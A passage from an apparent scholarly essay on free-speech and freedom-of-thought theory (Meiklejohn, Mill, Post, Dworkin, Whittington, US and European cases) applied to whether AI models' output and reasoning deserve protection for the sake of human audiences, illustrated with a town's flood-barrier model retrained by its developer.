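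He applied the division strictly. He thought commercial radio had no claim to First Amendment protection, because broadcasters were "engaged in making money" and were corrupting their listeners' judgment. He also suggested that the country might have to restrict some atomic and bacteriological research, and that this wouldn't violate the First Amendment, though he took no final position.

This division fits badly with the town meeting. Suppose the only person who has tested the barrier's concrete is a lobbyist for a rival manufacturer. The residents need his results as much as a disinterested engineer's, and premise 3 contains nothing about motives. Yet Meiklejohn gives lobbyists as an example of private speakers. An AI developer that sells flood analyses raises the same difficulty, since it speaks for profit about a question before the voters. I think the better reading of his argument is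 that a speaker's motives may affect how far the audience trusts him, but not whether they may hear him.

### Chafee's complaint and the wider principle

Meiklejohn criticised Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor and the leading American scholar of free speech at the time, who had written that judges must balance the social interest in finding truth against the interest in public safety. Meiklejohn answered that a self-governing people uses the search for truth to decide what is safe, so weighing one against the other is like weighing the judge against the defendant.

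Chafee reviewed the book in 1949 and complained that its principle was too narrow. He argued that nearly every subject has a public side, so the line between public and private speech is much less clear than Meiklejohn supposed. And if science, scholarship and art count as private speech, they lose the First Amendment's protection, although people value them for reasons that have little to do with voting. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that later critics made similar complaints and added that the text of the Constitution doesn't justify the division.

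Meiklejohn's 1961 article widened the principle without changing its basis. He argued that voters need knowledge, intelligence and "sensitivity to human values" as well as arguments about the question on the ballot. He extended absolute protection to education, philosophy and the sciences, and literature and the arts, alongside public discussion of public issues. The law professor Harry Kalven had read him as implying that people don't need novels or paintings to vote. Meiklejohn replied that they need them "because they will be called upon to vote". A novel can change a reader's view of what people are like and how others may influence them, which affects how she judges a law on prisons or schools.

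This answers the charge that he left out science and art, but it makes the limits of protection harder to find, since almost anything a person reads might improve her judgment. Meiklejohn excluded some speech by considering how people use words as well as what the words are about. A false attack on a neighbour's reputation is unprotected, but the same attack is protected if a citizen makes it to show that a candidate is unfit for office. Perjury, false advertising and incitement to murder are also unprotected. Part of Chafee's complaint still stands. The argument now protects a physicist who wants to understand distant galaxies, but only because her work might make somebody a better voter, which is an odd account of why the work matters.

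### From speech to thought

Meiklejohn also applied the wider principle to thought. In the 1948 book he had already described censorship as a "mutilation of the thinking process of the community". In the 1961 article he argued that officials may regulate when, where and how an individual voter speaks, but may not tell her what to believe. They may require her to support the Constitution, but never to believe in it. They may not make her reveal how she voted, or use legal compulsion to inquire into her political beliefs. These protections closely resemble those that human rights law gives to the forum internum, but Meiklejohn derives them from the citizen's job as a voter, since she couldn't judge officials if she had to believe what they told her.

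Justice Louis Brandeis had made the connection in 1927, in *Whitney v. California*. California had convicted Anita Whitney for helping to organise the state's Communist Labor Party, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Brandeis accepted the result, largely because of how her lawyers had argued the case, but wrote a separate opinion that became far more famous than the majority's. He said the founders of the United States believed that "freedom to think as you will and to speak as you think" was indispensable for discovering and spreading political truth. Thinking comes first in that phrase because people must be free to work out an objection before anyone can raise it at a meeting. Brandeis also said that the founders valued liberty both as an end and as a means, so he would have rejected a purely instrumental account.

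### Witnesses, voters and moderators

Whether Meiklejohn's premises require a thinker with feelings depends on the thinker's role in the meeting. When a hydrologist gives evidence about the barrier, the residents need her to have relevant information and to present it in a form they can weigh. Whether she feels anything while she speaks makes no difference to them. If an AI model without experiences supplied the same analysis, every premise of the argument would still be true.

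Meiklejohn thinks voters need to hear conflicting views because those views are relevant. He does describe them as views that someone has "responsibly entertained," and a model without experiences perhaps entertains nothing, but a resident who finds the model's analysis convincing can present it herself. His example of the twenty party members matters more in practice, because it implies that if a model writes one objection in a thousand wordings, the meeting needs to hear it only once.

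Meiklejohn says self-government rests on a compact in which citizens make the laws as equals and then obey them, including laws they voted against and laws that tax them or send them to war. Each citizen is both ruler and subject, and Meiklejohn distinguishes her consent from the submission of a slave, who obeys because someone stronger compels him.

Today's AI models don't fill this role. No town has admitted one to its compact, and a developer can change a model without its agreement. A future system without experiences could cast a ballot and comply with the result, but it is less clear whether it could be a voter in Meiklejohn's sense. He explains consent in terms of reasoning and using one's mind to direct one's behaviour, which may not require feelings. It is harder to see how such a system could make the sacrifices, since a system that can't be better or worse off would have nothing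 at stake when it voted for a tax or a war. Counting votes would also be a problem, because an operator can run one model as a thousand copies, and the principle of political equality doesn't make it obvious how many votes they should have.

Meiklejohn also says that when citizens vote, they must know the truth themselves, and that it isn't enough for some scholar or administrator to know it. So even if a model correctly predicts that the barrier will collapse, the residents still need to understand why they should believe the prediction.

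Citizens and witnesses also have different protections. In his 1961 article, Meiklejohn gives citizens absolute freedom of belief because they govern. A witness is heard for the audience's sake, and the audience can ask how she reached her conclusion. Under Meiklejohn's theory, an AI adviser would therefore have a strong claim to be heard, but no claim of its own to keep its reasoning private.

An AI model could also do some of the moderator's work, such as putting speakers in order or summarising written comments. This work requires impartiality between views but not feelings, and the residents would have to be able to overrule the model, as Meiklejohn's meeting can overrule its moderator.

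### American cases about audiences

The Supreme Court has several times considered whether an audience's rights can protect a message whose source has doubtful rights or none. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law under which postal officials held back unsealed foreign mail that the government classed as communist political propaganda, and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphlet publisher, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Court ruled for him without dissent. Returning the card revealed a reader's interest to the government, and Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the requirement would deter people from asking for what they wanted to read, especially those, such as teachers, whose jobs might be at risk.

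Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that the Court didn't have to decide whether a foreign government's propaganda has constitutional protection, because the addressees were claiming their own rights. He argued that freedom to publish would achieve little if willing readers couldn't receive what others published. He wrote that it would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

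Listeners fared worse in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist journalist, to speak at universities. A statute barred people who advocated communist doctrines from entering the country, and the Attorney General refused to waive it, saying Mandel had gone beyond the stated purposes of an earlier visit. Mandel had no constitutional right to enter, so the case depended on the rights of the professors who wanted to hear him. A similar situation had angered Meiklejohn in 1948, when he wrote that what matters is the citizens' right to hear a foreigner rather than the foreigner's right to speak.

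The Court agreed that the professors had a First Amendment interest, even though they could read Mandel's books or hear him by telephone. But it ruled against them by six votes to three, holding that when the government excludes a foreigner for a reason that is legitimate on its face and given in good faith, judges won't weigh that reason against the listeners' interest. The decision depends heavily on the government's unusually broad power over immigration, but it shows that a court can recognise a listener's interest and still give it almost no weight.

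In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money to influence referendums that didn't materially affect their business. The law specified that votes on taxing individuals' income didn't count as affecting it. Two banks and three companies wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the courts should ask whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than what rights corporations have, as the state courts had done. He reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public doesn't depend on whether it comes from a corporation or an individual.

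Justice Byron White replied in dissent that the state had given corporations special legal advantages for making money, and could stop them from using the resulting wealth to dominate politics. Powell found no evidence that corporate spending had overwhelmed the state's referendums. In Meiklejohn's terms, White wanted a moderator to stop rich speakers from taking all the speaking time. The Massachusetts law went further and silenced corporations on the subject altogether.

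*Lamont* and *Bellotti* support the claim that a message can deserve protection whatever its source, and Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also relies on the rights of human listeners when discussing AI output. But in all three cases the source already had something to say, and the government was stopping it from reaching an audience. None involved interference with how a source forms its views. If a developer retrains the flood model until it no longer finds the weakness in the barrier, the residents have no existing message to demand, unlike the recipient of the detained magazine in *Lamont*.

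### Post on taking part

Robert Post, an American constitutional scholar, thinks the town meeting is a misleading model for public debate in a whole society. A meeting has an agreed agenda, so its moderator can tell when a speaker is off topic. Across a whole country, people disagree about what should be on the agenda, which facts are relevant and when criticism becomes abuse. Any official who settles these questions is deciding part of the political dispute.

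Dry (1994), in *Free Speech in Political Philosophy and Its Relation to American Constitutional Law*, raises the related objection that the model neglects representation. Modern citizens mostly choose the people who will decide, and rarely vote directly on a school or a flood barrier. Meiklejohn could answer that citizens must still judge what their representatives have done, and need much the same information to do it.

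Post's deeper objection is that self-government requires more than informed voting. In a lecture published by the Tanner Lectures (2024), he distinguishes two forms that Americans have given to self-determination. In republican representation, the people elect those who govern, and in democratic deliberation, citizens continually take part in forming public opinion. For Post, people who lose a vote can regard the government as their own because they take part in this deliberation. On this view, Meiklejohn's nineteen silent party members lose something when the moderator tells them that their argument has already been heard, even though the audience loses nothing.

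Meiklejohn has a partial reply, since the nineteen can still vote and share in making the rules, and a meeting with no time limits would never reach a decision. He also wanted citizens to do more than listen. In the 1961 article he proposed publicly funded centres in every village and city district where people could meet to discuss policy, so that every citizen would share actively in governing. But he valued those discussions chiefly because they would make people better at governing, whereas Post values participation because it makes the government legitimate in the participants' eyes.

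Post's reason for protecting speakers doesn't extend to a speaker that can't come to see a government as its own. He says this himself about ordinary business corporations, whose speech he would protect for the information it gives the public. An AI model without experiences would be in the same position. Accepting Post's objection therefore strengthens the case for people's freedom to speak, but the model's speech would be protected only as a useful source of information. It also gives citizens a reason to mind if machine-written contributions take up time they could have used to speak, even when those contributions are better than theirs.

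### Could the people vote for censorship?

Schauer raised a paradox about arguments from democracy. Suppose the residents, after a full and fair debate, vote 60 to 40 to build the barrier and ban further criticism of it. If the people are sovereign, it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to do this. A court that strikes down the ban protects free speech by overruling the people, and the more seriously we take their right to govern, the harder this is to justify. Dry makes a similar point about Meiklejohn, that when the Supreme Court strikes down a law against some kind of speech, it takes the question away from the citizens, whereas legislators who pass such a law can always reconsider it.

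Meiklejohn's book suggests a reply, although he was answering a different critic. Free people must be their own masters, he says, which includes recognising the limits of their wisdom and temper. They set limits on themselves through their own political procedures, and can reinterpret or even abolish those limits. On this view, the First Amendment is a standing instruction from the people to their agents in Congress. A judge who enforces it against a hasty statute is carrying out the people's more considered decision.

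This argument works well against Congress, but it can't show that free speech must be permanent. If the people can abolish the limit by amending the Constitution, a large and patient enough majority can vote for censorship. Meiklejohn could reply that they would be giving up self-government, as a nation might by electing a dictator for life. That may be a good reason to vote against the amendment, but it doesn't show that the people lack the authority to pass it.

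A stronger reply applies Joshi's point about future evidence to later votes. Suppose an engineer writes a report a year after the barrier vote that would change the minds of 15 of the 60 residents in the majority. If residents could read it, the town would vote 55 to 45 to change the plan. But the ban prevents anyone from publishing it, so the 60 don't change their minds and the barrier goes ahead. Dry is right that the town could formally reconsider, but the ban keeps residents from seeing the report that would have prompted them to. The residents who voted for the ban governed themselves that day, but left themselves unable to judge the plan properly a year later. A people that wants to keep governing itself has reason to stop any single vote from impairing its later judgment in this way.

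That reply isn't an objection to every vote to limit speech or control a source of advice. If the town votes to use an AI model only when an independent engineer can inspect its reasoning, residents at the next meeting will know at least as much as before. But if the town votes to make the developer train the model never to conclude that the barrier is unsafe, they may have to decide without the analysis they most need.

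## The objection that justifying free thought by results misses the thinker

Mill and Meiklejohn both explain why other people should want a dissenter to think freely. If a government imprisons her for her opinions, the harm on their accounts is that her neighbours won't hear some truths and will vote in ignorance. Most of us would say she has the main complaint. Several critics have concluded that defending free thought by its results leaves out the thinker. It isn't obvious, though, that an AI model without experiences is someone who could be wronged in this way.

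### A contented society that fears heresy

The American law professor Andrew Koppelman argued in his 2021 essay *In Praise of Evil Thoughts* that democracy, truth and autonomy, the usual grounds for free speech, don't capture what Mill feared. Mill would have dreaded living in a society cowed by fear of heresy, yet such a society could still have democracy, many true beliefs and even autonomy.

We can test this by imagining a town where everyone belongs to a strict church. No law forbids any book, but the residents avoid unorthodox ideas because they fear what those ideas would do to them. They hold honest elections, and no official screens anyone's opinions, so the town obeys Meiklejohn's rule. Nothing in medicine or engineering counts as heresy, so its hospitals and bridges are excellent and its residents hold as many true beliefs as people elsewhere.

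Whether the town's residents are autonomous depends on the definition. If autonomy means having thoughts that no outside pressure has shaped, they lack it, as everyone does. If it means living by values one accepts on reflection, many of them are autonomous. A resident may have considered her fear of heresy and approved of it, as a recovering alcoholic approves of his habit of crossing the road to avoid a bar.

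A defender of the usual grounds can answer that the town is relying on luck. Some heresy may turn out to be true and to matter in an election, and nobody will be ready to consider it. But even if the luck held for two centuries, Mill would think the residents stunted. He wrote in *On Liberty* that great individual thinkers have appeared in a general atmosphere of mental slavery, but that it has never produced "an intellectually active people". Koppelman concludes that Mill prized an open, fearless character. Someone with that character can think an evil idea through and reject it without feeling in danger.

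This reading of Mill is persuasive, but it is closer to justifying free thought by results than it first seems. Free thought helps to produce a fearless character, so a defender of that justification can count such a character as a good result. The reading mainly changes who benefits, since the residents of the fearful town lose something as thinkers even if they lose nothing as an audience or an electorate.

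### Whether an unfeeling system could be fearless

This character consists partly of habits, such as taking unwelcome hypotheses seriously and giving up a favourite conclusion when the evidence goes against it. A system without experiences could have these habits. The flood model showed something like them when it reached a conclusion that councils disliked, and its developer may have removed them by retraining it.

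Fearlessness is harder to attribute to a machine. A pocket calculator isn't afraid of any answer, but we don't call it brave, because it has nothing to lose. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) reports a related argument by Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that language models can't make assertions because only a speaker whom others can sanction can assert anything. We stop trusting a thermometer that gives bad readings, but that isn't bad for the thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility isn't bad for a language model either, even one that adjusts to our feedback. If they are right, an unfeeling model also risks nothing by reaching an unpopular conclusion, so it can't be brave.

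Koppelman's argument concerns what sort of people a society produces, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI model can feel. Mill imagined "automatons in human form" that could grow corn, fight battles and say prayers. He thought exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss, because what people are like matters as well as what they do. This gives us no reason to make an unfeeling model bold for its own sake.

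The argument might still apply to models through their users. Someone who works out her opinions with an AI assistant that avoids every heretical idea may learn to avoid them too. An assistant that does all the bold thinking might also leave her feeling no need to do any herself. Psychologists would have to find out which effect is stronger, but for Koppelman's purposes only the effect on the user matters.

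### What a machine's rights would be for

A right normally belongs to somebody, and it's hard to see how an entity without interests could have one. Brown considers the view that whatever produces speech is a speaker, and that every speaker should have speech rights. Brown replies, "if the speaking machine lacks interests, what are its rights for?" We can ask the same about a right to think. If a model loses nothing when its developer rewrites its reasoning, a right against rewriting seems to protect nobody.

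John Basl and Joseph Bowen, in *AI As a Moral Right-Holder* (2020), start from the interest theory of rights, which holds that only something with interests, or a well-being, can have rights. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI system can hold moral rights only if it has a well-being, meaning that things can go better or worse for it.
2. It has a well-being only if it is conscious.
3. Current AI systems are not conscious.
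4. So current AI systems hold no moral rights.

Brown notes that step 3 is uncertain. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher of mind, argues that neither experts nor the public know whether AI systems are conscious, and that they are unlikely to find out soon. Brown adds that we might give AI systems rights as a precaution, in case they are conscious, since a mistake could be a very serious moral wrong. But if we assume that the model has no experiences, step 3 is true by assumption and the argument depends on the first two steps. Mogensen reports in *Once More Without Feeling* that many philosophers think moral standing requires consciousness, but that the number who disagree appears to be growing. Someone might hold, for example, that things go well for a system when it achieves its goals, whether or not it feels anything. On that view, a model that has its own goals but feels nothing could have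 an interest in reasoning freely.

Christian List, another philosopher whom Brown discusses, thinks an AI system can be an agent if it represents the world, has goals and can act on both. He says the same about some organisations, so if sophisticated agency were enough for moral status, a sufficiently well-organised company could have the moral status of a person. List could avoid this by reserving moral status for human beings, but he thinks that would be arbitrary and would exclude great apes. He therefore proposes that an entity can have non-derivative rights, the kind it holds because it matters in itself, only if it has consciousness or the potential for it.

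List's condition doesn't apply to derivative rights. A university can own buildings and make contracts because society wants teaching and research, and nobody has to believe that the university has feelings. List would give AI systems such rights if and only if doing so served beings who matter in themselves. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly distinguishes rights given to AI because people find it expedient from rights grounded in an AI system's nature. So the answer to Brown's question is that the machine's rights would be for other people, as Brown also says.

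In *Who Has Rights?*, Sunstein takes a stricter position. He argues that an AI system without emotions has no moral rights and should have no legal rights, though he presents this as a picture he hopes readers will find congenial, without claiming to prove it. As a general principle about legal rights, it excludes too much, since companies have legal rights without having emotions. But Sunstein also defends the rights of people who want to hear AI output, so he could say that if the flood analysis needs protection, the law should give the right to the residents and none to the model.

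That would be simpler, and it would avoid Corbin's problem of rights that benefit the wrong people. But the residents may never learn that the developer has retrained the model, and they can't complain about losing a warning that nobody wrote. A legislature might therefore give the right to the model and appoint a public trustee to enforce it, since a right enforced by the developer would do nothing to stop the retraining.

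Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's output is its own. Massaro and Norton, whom Brown quotes, suggest that some systems may be independent enough for us to call their speech "theirs, not ours". Tim Wu answers that speaking machines are tools for other people's communication, since they can't identify with the information they handle. Garvey objects that much human speech comes from unconscious emotion rather than reflection. Brown replies that people can at least endorse or reject what they have said, though they often don't, and doubts that AI systems can. A reasoning model does review and correct its own working, so the remaining dispute is whether endorsement requires more than that. The residents don't have to settle this, because they need the warning to be right regardless of whose it is.

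### Protection that depends on the results

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing in The New York Review of Books, described the instrumental case for free speech as a "collective bet" that free speech will do more good than harm in the long run. He thought this case more fragile than one based on people's status as responsible moral agents, because the goals it appeals to may sometimes favour restricting speech.

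Dworkin's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a city commissioner over a newspaper advertisement that described the police's treatment of black protesters and contained some factual mistakes. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, holding that a public official can't win a libel case unless the publisher knew that a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Justice Brennan defended this rule mainly by arguing that criticism of officials is good for politics. Dworkin welcomed the rule but regretted the reasoning, because it doesn't explain some later decisions. In one, a federal court ruled that neo-Nazis could march with swastikas through Skokie, an Illinois village where many Holocaust survivors lived. Dworkin doubted that such speech helps voters choose better leaders or policies.

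In *A new map of censorship*, Dworkin (1994) concludes that a basic right to free speech can't rest on arguments like Mill's. He grounds the right in the respect a government owes to everyone it rules. He argues that even under generals who allow no real vote, people must be free to speak out, if only to bear witness to a wrong "out of self-respect". Meiklejohn's argument doesn't cover these people, because it applies only where citizens govern themselves.

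The same good result can also support opposite policies. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Brown imagines two laws. One bans selling chatbots that fail safety tests, and the other bans selling chatbots unless their developers can show that the chatbots are politically balanced. Both laws violate citizens' right to information if that right requires an unregulated market in ideas, but the right may require both laws if it obliges the state to make sure citizens are well informed.

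Justifying protection by its results also affects who can give it up. If every resident voted to retrain the flood model because its warnings are upsetting, the decision might be foolish, or unfair to their children or later residents. But if the protection existed only for the sake of people who live behind the barrier, the decision would not wrong the model. A dissident's neighbours can't give up her freedom of thought, because it belongs to her. A purely instrumental defence has trouble explaining why, which is a serious defect in a theory of human freedom. It is not a defect when the theory is applied to an unfeeling model, since on Basl and Bowen's view nobody has been left out.

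### Firm rules for fallible officials

Defenders of instrumental grounds can give Dworkin their usual reply, that we should judge a rule by its overall results rather than by its result in each case. An essay in Public Discourse (2018) uses age limits for voting to show how a firm rule can do better than case-by-case judgment. A fixed age produces many errors, since some people below it would vote sensibly and some above it won't. But officials who tested each person's maturity would also make errors, and could favour the party they preferred.

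Howard calls theorists "minimalists" if they defend free speech mainly as a response to the malice, corruption and incompetence of governments. Minimalists don't have to believe in a moral right to free speech. Whittington (2024), in *Should We Trust the Censor?*, accepts the arguments from truth, democracy and dignity to some degree, but he relies chiefly on distrust of censors. He worries that officials with the power to suppress Nazis would also use it against valuable speech, not that suppressing Nazis would deprive people of interesting ideas.

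His example is the American exception for "fighting words", insults likely to provoke immediate violence. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1942 in a case about a man who called a police officer "a damned fascist". Several later cases also involved people whom the police had arrested for insulting them. The rule against provoking violence had given officers a way to punish their critics, and the Court gradually narrowed it.

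Whether a firm rule against suppressing arguments does better than case-by-case judgment depends on how often the judge errs. Suppose an official reviews 90 useful arguments and 10 harmful ones. She correctly suppresses 8 of the harmful ones, preventing 5 units of damage each time, or 40 in total. If she also suppresses 5 useful arguments worth 10 units each, she loses 50, and the rule would have been better. If she wrongly suppresses only 3, she loses 30, and case-by-case judgment is better. She is badly placed to estimate her own error rate. Critics of the police would add that her errors won't be random, because she will tend to see harm in arguments against herself.

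This reply makes protection more secure, but society could still drop the rule if officials became reliable enough. The reply also gives the thinker no claim of her own.

### When the official is an AI developer

According to Whittington, advocates of restriction too readily trust the judgment of people such as technology company employees. The flood model's developer fits this description. It retrained the model because councils had complained, so its mistakes will tend to suppress analyses that are correct but unwelcome. A developer also has wider reach than a police officer, who can arrest only a few critics at a time, because it can retrain a model once and deploy it everywhere.

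A government can obey a rule against altering people's thoughts by leaving them alone. But a model can't reason until training has shaped its weights, and every choice of data and scoring affects what it will conclude, so a developer could obey a similar rule only by not making models.

A narrower rule could still be firm. For example, a law might forbid developers from letting a training score depend on the content of the chain of thought, which would keep λ, the weight on disfavoured reasoning, at zero. An inspector could check this without judging the quality of any reasoning. But a developer could obey the rule and still defeat its purpose by giving a low score to every final answer that predicts the barrier's failure. The model might then stop looking for weaknesses in barriers.

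Mistakes also have different consequences for AI. When a government wrongly leaves a bad opinion alone, other people can often refute it before anyone acts on it. An AI agent may act on its own reasoning within seconds, and every copy may make the same mistake. Correcting a model is also easier to undo than persecuting a person, because the developer can keep the old weights, test the new version on past floods whose outcomes engineers know, and go back if it does worse. In the arithmetic above, these differences increase the harm of leaving bad reasoning alone and reduce the harm of a mistaken correction. Both make a firm rule less attractive, provided that somebody runs the tests and is willing to restore the old version.

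Whittington stresses that choosing a rule and choosing who will apply it are separate decisions. American film censorship shows why both matter. Cities once had their own censorship boards, and New York's approval of a film didn't stop Boston from banning it. Local governments later left ratings to the film industry, and parents who distrust the industry can consult outside rating services. Parents can also watch the films themselves, but the public usually can't see how a developer trained its model. If developers under commercial pressure both write and enforce their own rule, it gives the public little protection against the motives that made the rule necessary.

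Whittington's discussion of impeachment suggests making a decision harder to take, rather than banning it or leaving it to free discretion. The House of Representatives can impeach an official by a simple majority, but the Senate needs two-thirds of the members present to remove him. A law could likewise require engineers outside the company to approve any change to how a flood model reasons before the developer makes it. This would protect the residents from a developer that wanted to silence complaints, while still letting the developer fix a model that was wrong.

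### A derivative and qualified protection

On these arguments, a model without experiences can be protected only for people's sake, and people could limit that protection when correcting the model served them better. Human beings, as McCarthy-Jones explains, have absolute protection for the forum internum.

Absolute protection can still have uncertain boundaries. Shaheed lists manipulation as one possible test of when it is impermissible to alter someone's thoughts. In *Enslaving Minds*, Ligthart (2025) rejects that test and explores exploitation instead. To exploit someone is, roughly, to take unfair advantage of them, so this idea would be hard to apply to a model that feels nothing. A developer that adjusts such a model can take unfair advantage only of the people who rely on it.

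A conscious system might have a stronger claim, although even *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which bases the rights of AI persons on their dignity, would balance those rights against others. The flood model feels nothing, so it has no such claim. If it began giving false assurances during a storm, the town could overwrite its reasoning without wronging it, but doing the same to the town's hydrologist would wrong her, however mistaken she was.

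## The case that truth and self-government favour protecting AI deliberation

If a model that feels nothing can be protected only for people's sake, the case for protecting its reasoning has to start from what people lose when someone interferes with it. Legal scholars have long debated the closely related question of whether a government may censor the output of AI systems. Several argue that it generally may not, because censorship would wrong the people who want to read that output. These scholars are defending a model's output, so extending their position to the reasoning behind it takes a further step.

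### Protecting answers for their audience

Massaro and Norton (2016), in *Siri-ously?*, found surprisingly little in the usual theories of free speech that would exclude a machine. This is because, as Norton later explained in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, most theories value speech for helping listeners to govern themselves, learn and make their own choices. Even theories based on distrust of government mainly protect listeners from officials who would control what they hear. The exception is the theory that values speech as the speaker's own self-expression. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, conclude that the First Amendment may protect speech by "strong AI", meaning hypothetical machines that can actually think. They add that if this seems odd or even dangerous, the fault lies in free speech law, not the technology.

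This is mostly a claim about where existing law leads. Massaro and Norton call the outcome possible but not inevitable, and think concern for listeners can justify regulating machine speech as well as protecting it. Norton compares machine speech with advertising. The law protects truthful advertisements because consumers want information, and it lets governments ban misleading ones for the same reason. She would let a government require labels on machine-written speech, because people use the source of a message to judge how far to trust it.

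In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) say they think existing AI programs have "no self to express" and no constitutional rights. They admit that it is hard to decide whether a company's own rights cover text that nobody at the company wrote or foresaw, but the rights of listeners may make an answer unnecessary. If free speech serves self-government and the search for truth, it must protect the people who use what they hear to vote and to work out what is true. If a state restricted AI output that criticises the government or discusses climate change, its citizens would lose arguments they might have found persuasive, just as they would if it banned the works of a dead author such as Machiavelli.

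Sunstein reaches a similar result by distinguishing between kinds of restriction. A ban on negative statements about the president discriminates by viewpoint, which American courts almost never allow. A ban on discussing foreign policy discriminates by subject, which courts usually reject too. But a rule that applies regardless of content, such as a pause on some kinds of AI or a university's ban on language models in exams, can stand if it serves an important enough purpose. Sunstein applies the ban on viewpoint discrimination even to the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that answers questions when shaken. A law requiring the toy to answer favourably about the president would be unconstitutional because it would violate the rights of the people who play with it. Neither the toy nor AI has rights of its own, and Sunstein says that the government may stop an AI system that is operating on its own.

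*Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) relies on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to receive information and ideas as well as to impart them. A program probably can't complain under the Convention, because a complainant must be the victim of a violation, but its users can. When Turkey blocked all of YouTube to stop people from reaching ten pages, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a complaint from law professors who used the site, even though the order wasn't aimed at them. Bassini thinks suspicion of government is the best reason to cover AI output, since it applies whoever or whatever wrote the text. Even if Article 10 covers AI output, a state could still ban some of it, such as defamatory answers, if it could justify the ban.

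Volokh and colleagues, Sunstein and Bassini all base their case on the audience's interests and give the AI system no right of its own. Massaro and colleagues go further for strong AI, but they too base the protection on its value to people. Courts have reasoned similarly about foreign propaganda (*Lamont*), a foreign lecturer (*Mandel*) and corporations (*Bellotti*). Critics such as Salib (2024) fear that protecting AI output would make it dangerously hard to pass safety laws.

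### Thinking with a machine

Mill held that people need to hear others' objections to think well. Many people now get some of those objections from a chatbot. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, cites polling from July 2025 in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information.

*Does AI have a right to free speech?* (McCarthy-Jones, 2023) treats this dependence as a question about freedom of thought. McCarthy-Jones adopts the legal scholar Marc Blitz's idea of "a right to think with technology", and worries that such thinking may not be free if AI has to be "safe", "aligned" and "loyal", as a petition for a pause in AI development demanded. Someone who works through a political question with a model relies on it to raise points she would have missed. A government that controls which points the model raises therefore controls part of her thinking, without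 reading or altering her mind.

McCarthy-Jones also describes the opposite danger, that an unconstrained AI system could become a "super-sophist", skilled at persuading people of falsehoods. It could capture their attention, discourage them from reflecting, intimidate them into silence, or produce so much text that few people heard anyone else. But other AI systems might correct the falsehoods, and people who usually avoid hard thinking might do more of it if machines kept challenging them. He offers these as possibilities and has no measurements to show which is more likely. He concludes that giving AI free speech rights would both support and undermine human thought, so governments should regulate AI but must show that their rules respect people's freedom to think.

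### From answers to reasoning

Each of these writers is concerned with what reaches the user. But a model's answer depends on its reasoning, so a government that can't ban an answer might get the same result by interfering earlier. The argument for protecting AI deliberation runs as follows:

1. People have a claim against a government that keeps ideas and information from them because it dislikes the content.
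2. A model's answers depend on the considerations it weighs.
3. Whoever decides which considerations a model may weigh therefore decides much of what its users can hear from it.
4. Users lose as much when a government removes the considerations behind an answer as when it removes the answer.

It follows that people also have a claim against a government that controls a model's reasoning because it dislikes the conclusions. None of the writers above extends their argument this far. McCarthy-Jones comes closest when he worries about compelled loyalty, but he is discussing a right to speak.

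The premises don't require the model to have feelings or to reason in the way people do. Volokh and colleagues deny that producing meaningful text shows that a program is reasoning, yet they accept that a company's choice of training sources and use of human feedback influence the output. Premise 2 requires only that kind of causal connection. How closely a model's answers follow its *written* reasoning is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by experiment.

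Interfering with reasoning can do more harm than banning an answer, because users are less likely to notice. Suppose a resident asks the flood model whether to move her mother out of a ground-floor flat. From an old survey, the model estimates a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the barrier will fail in the next severe flood. New rainfall figures are six times as likely if the barrier will fail as if it will hold. Taking them into account raises the odds to 6 to 19, a 24% chance of failure. If a filter blocks that answer, the resident sees a refusal and can ask an engineer. If the model has been trained to ignore the new figures, she gets an estimate of 5%, supported by reasons that may all be true. The same omission will affect the model's advice about insurance, evacuation routes and where to build a school.

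One objection to premise 1 is that the claim to receive information might cover only information that already exists, like the magazine that postal officials held back in *Lamont*. Barthold answers it with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained. A bookseller under such a law would stock fewer books, and the public would lose lawful ones as well as obscene ones. Readers therefore had a stake in books that would never have reached the shelf. Similarly, people who rely on a model have a stake in analyses that it would have produced if the government hadn't interfered.

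Barthold himself extends protection back to the training data, the goals of training and the limits developers place on their models. But he treats these as the developer's editorial choices, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. Under his argument, a government could not order the developer to remove the model's doubts about the barrier. But the developer would be protected if it chose to remove them itself, and the residents would lose the warning just as they would under a government order.

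### Truth-seeking as a condition of purchase

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It begins with something close to premise 2, that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into AI models can distort their output. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes giving priority to historical accuracy, according to the part of the definition quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). The order allows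 for technical limitations and for exceptions in national security systems.

The complaint behind the order has some basis. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and Google had to change it. The company's choices had distorted the historical pictures users asked for. Anyone who wants to protect AI deliberation for the sake of its audience should object to such distortion too.

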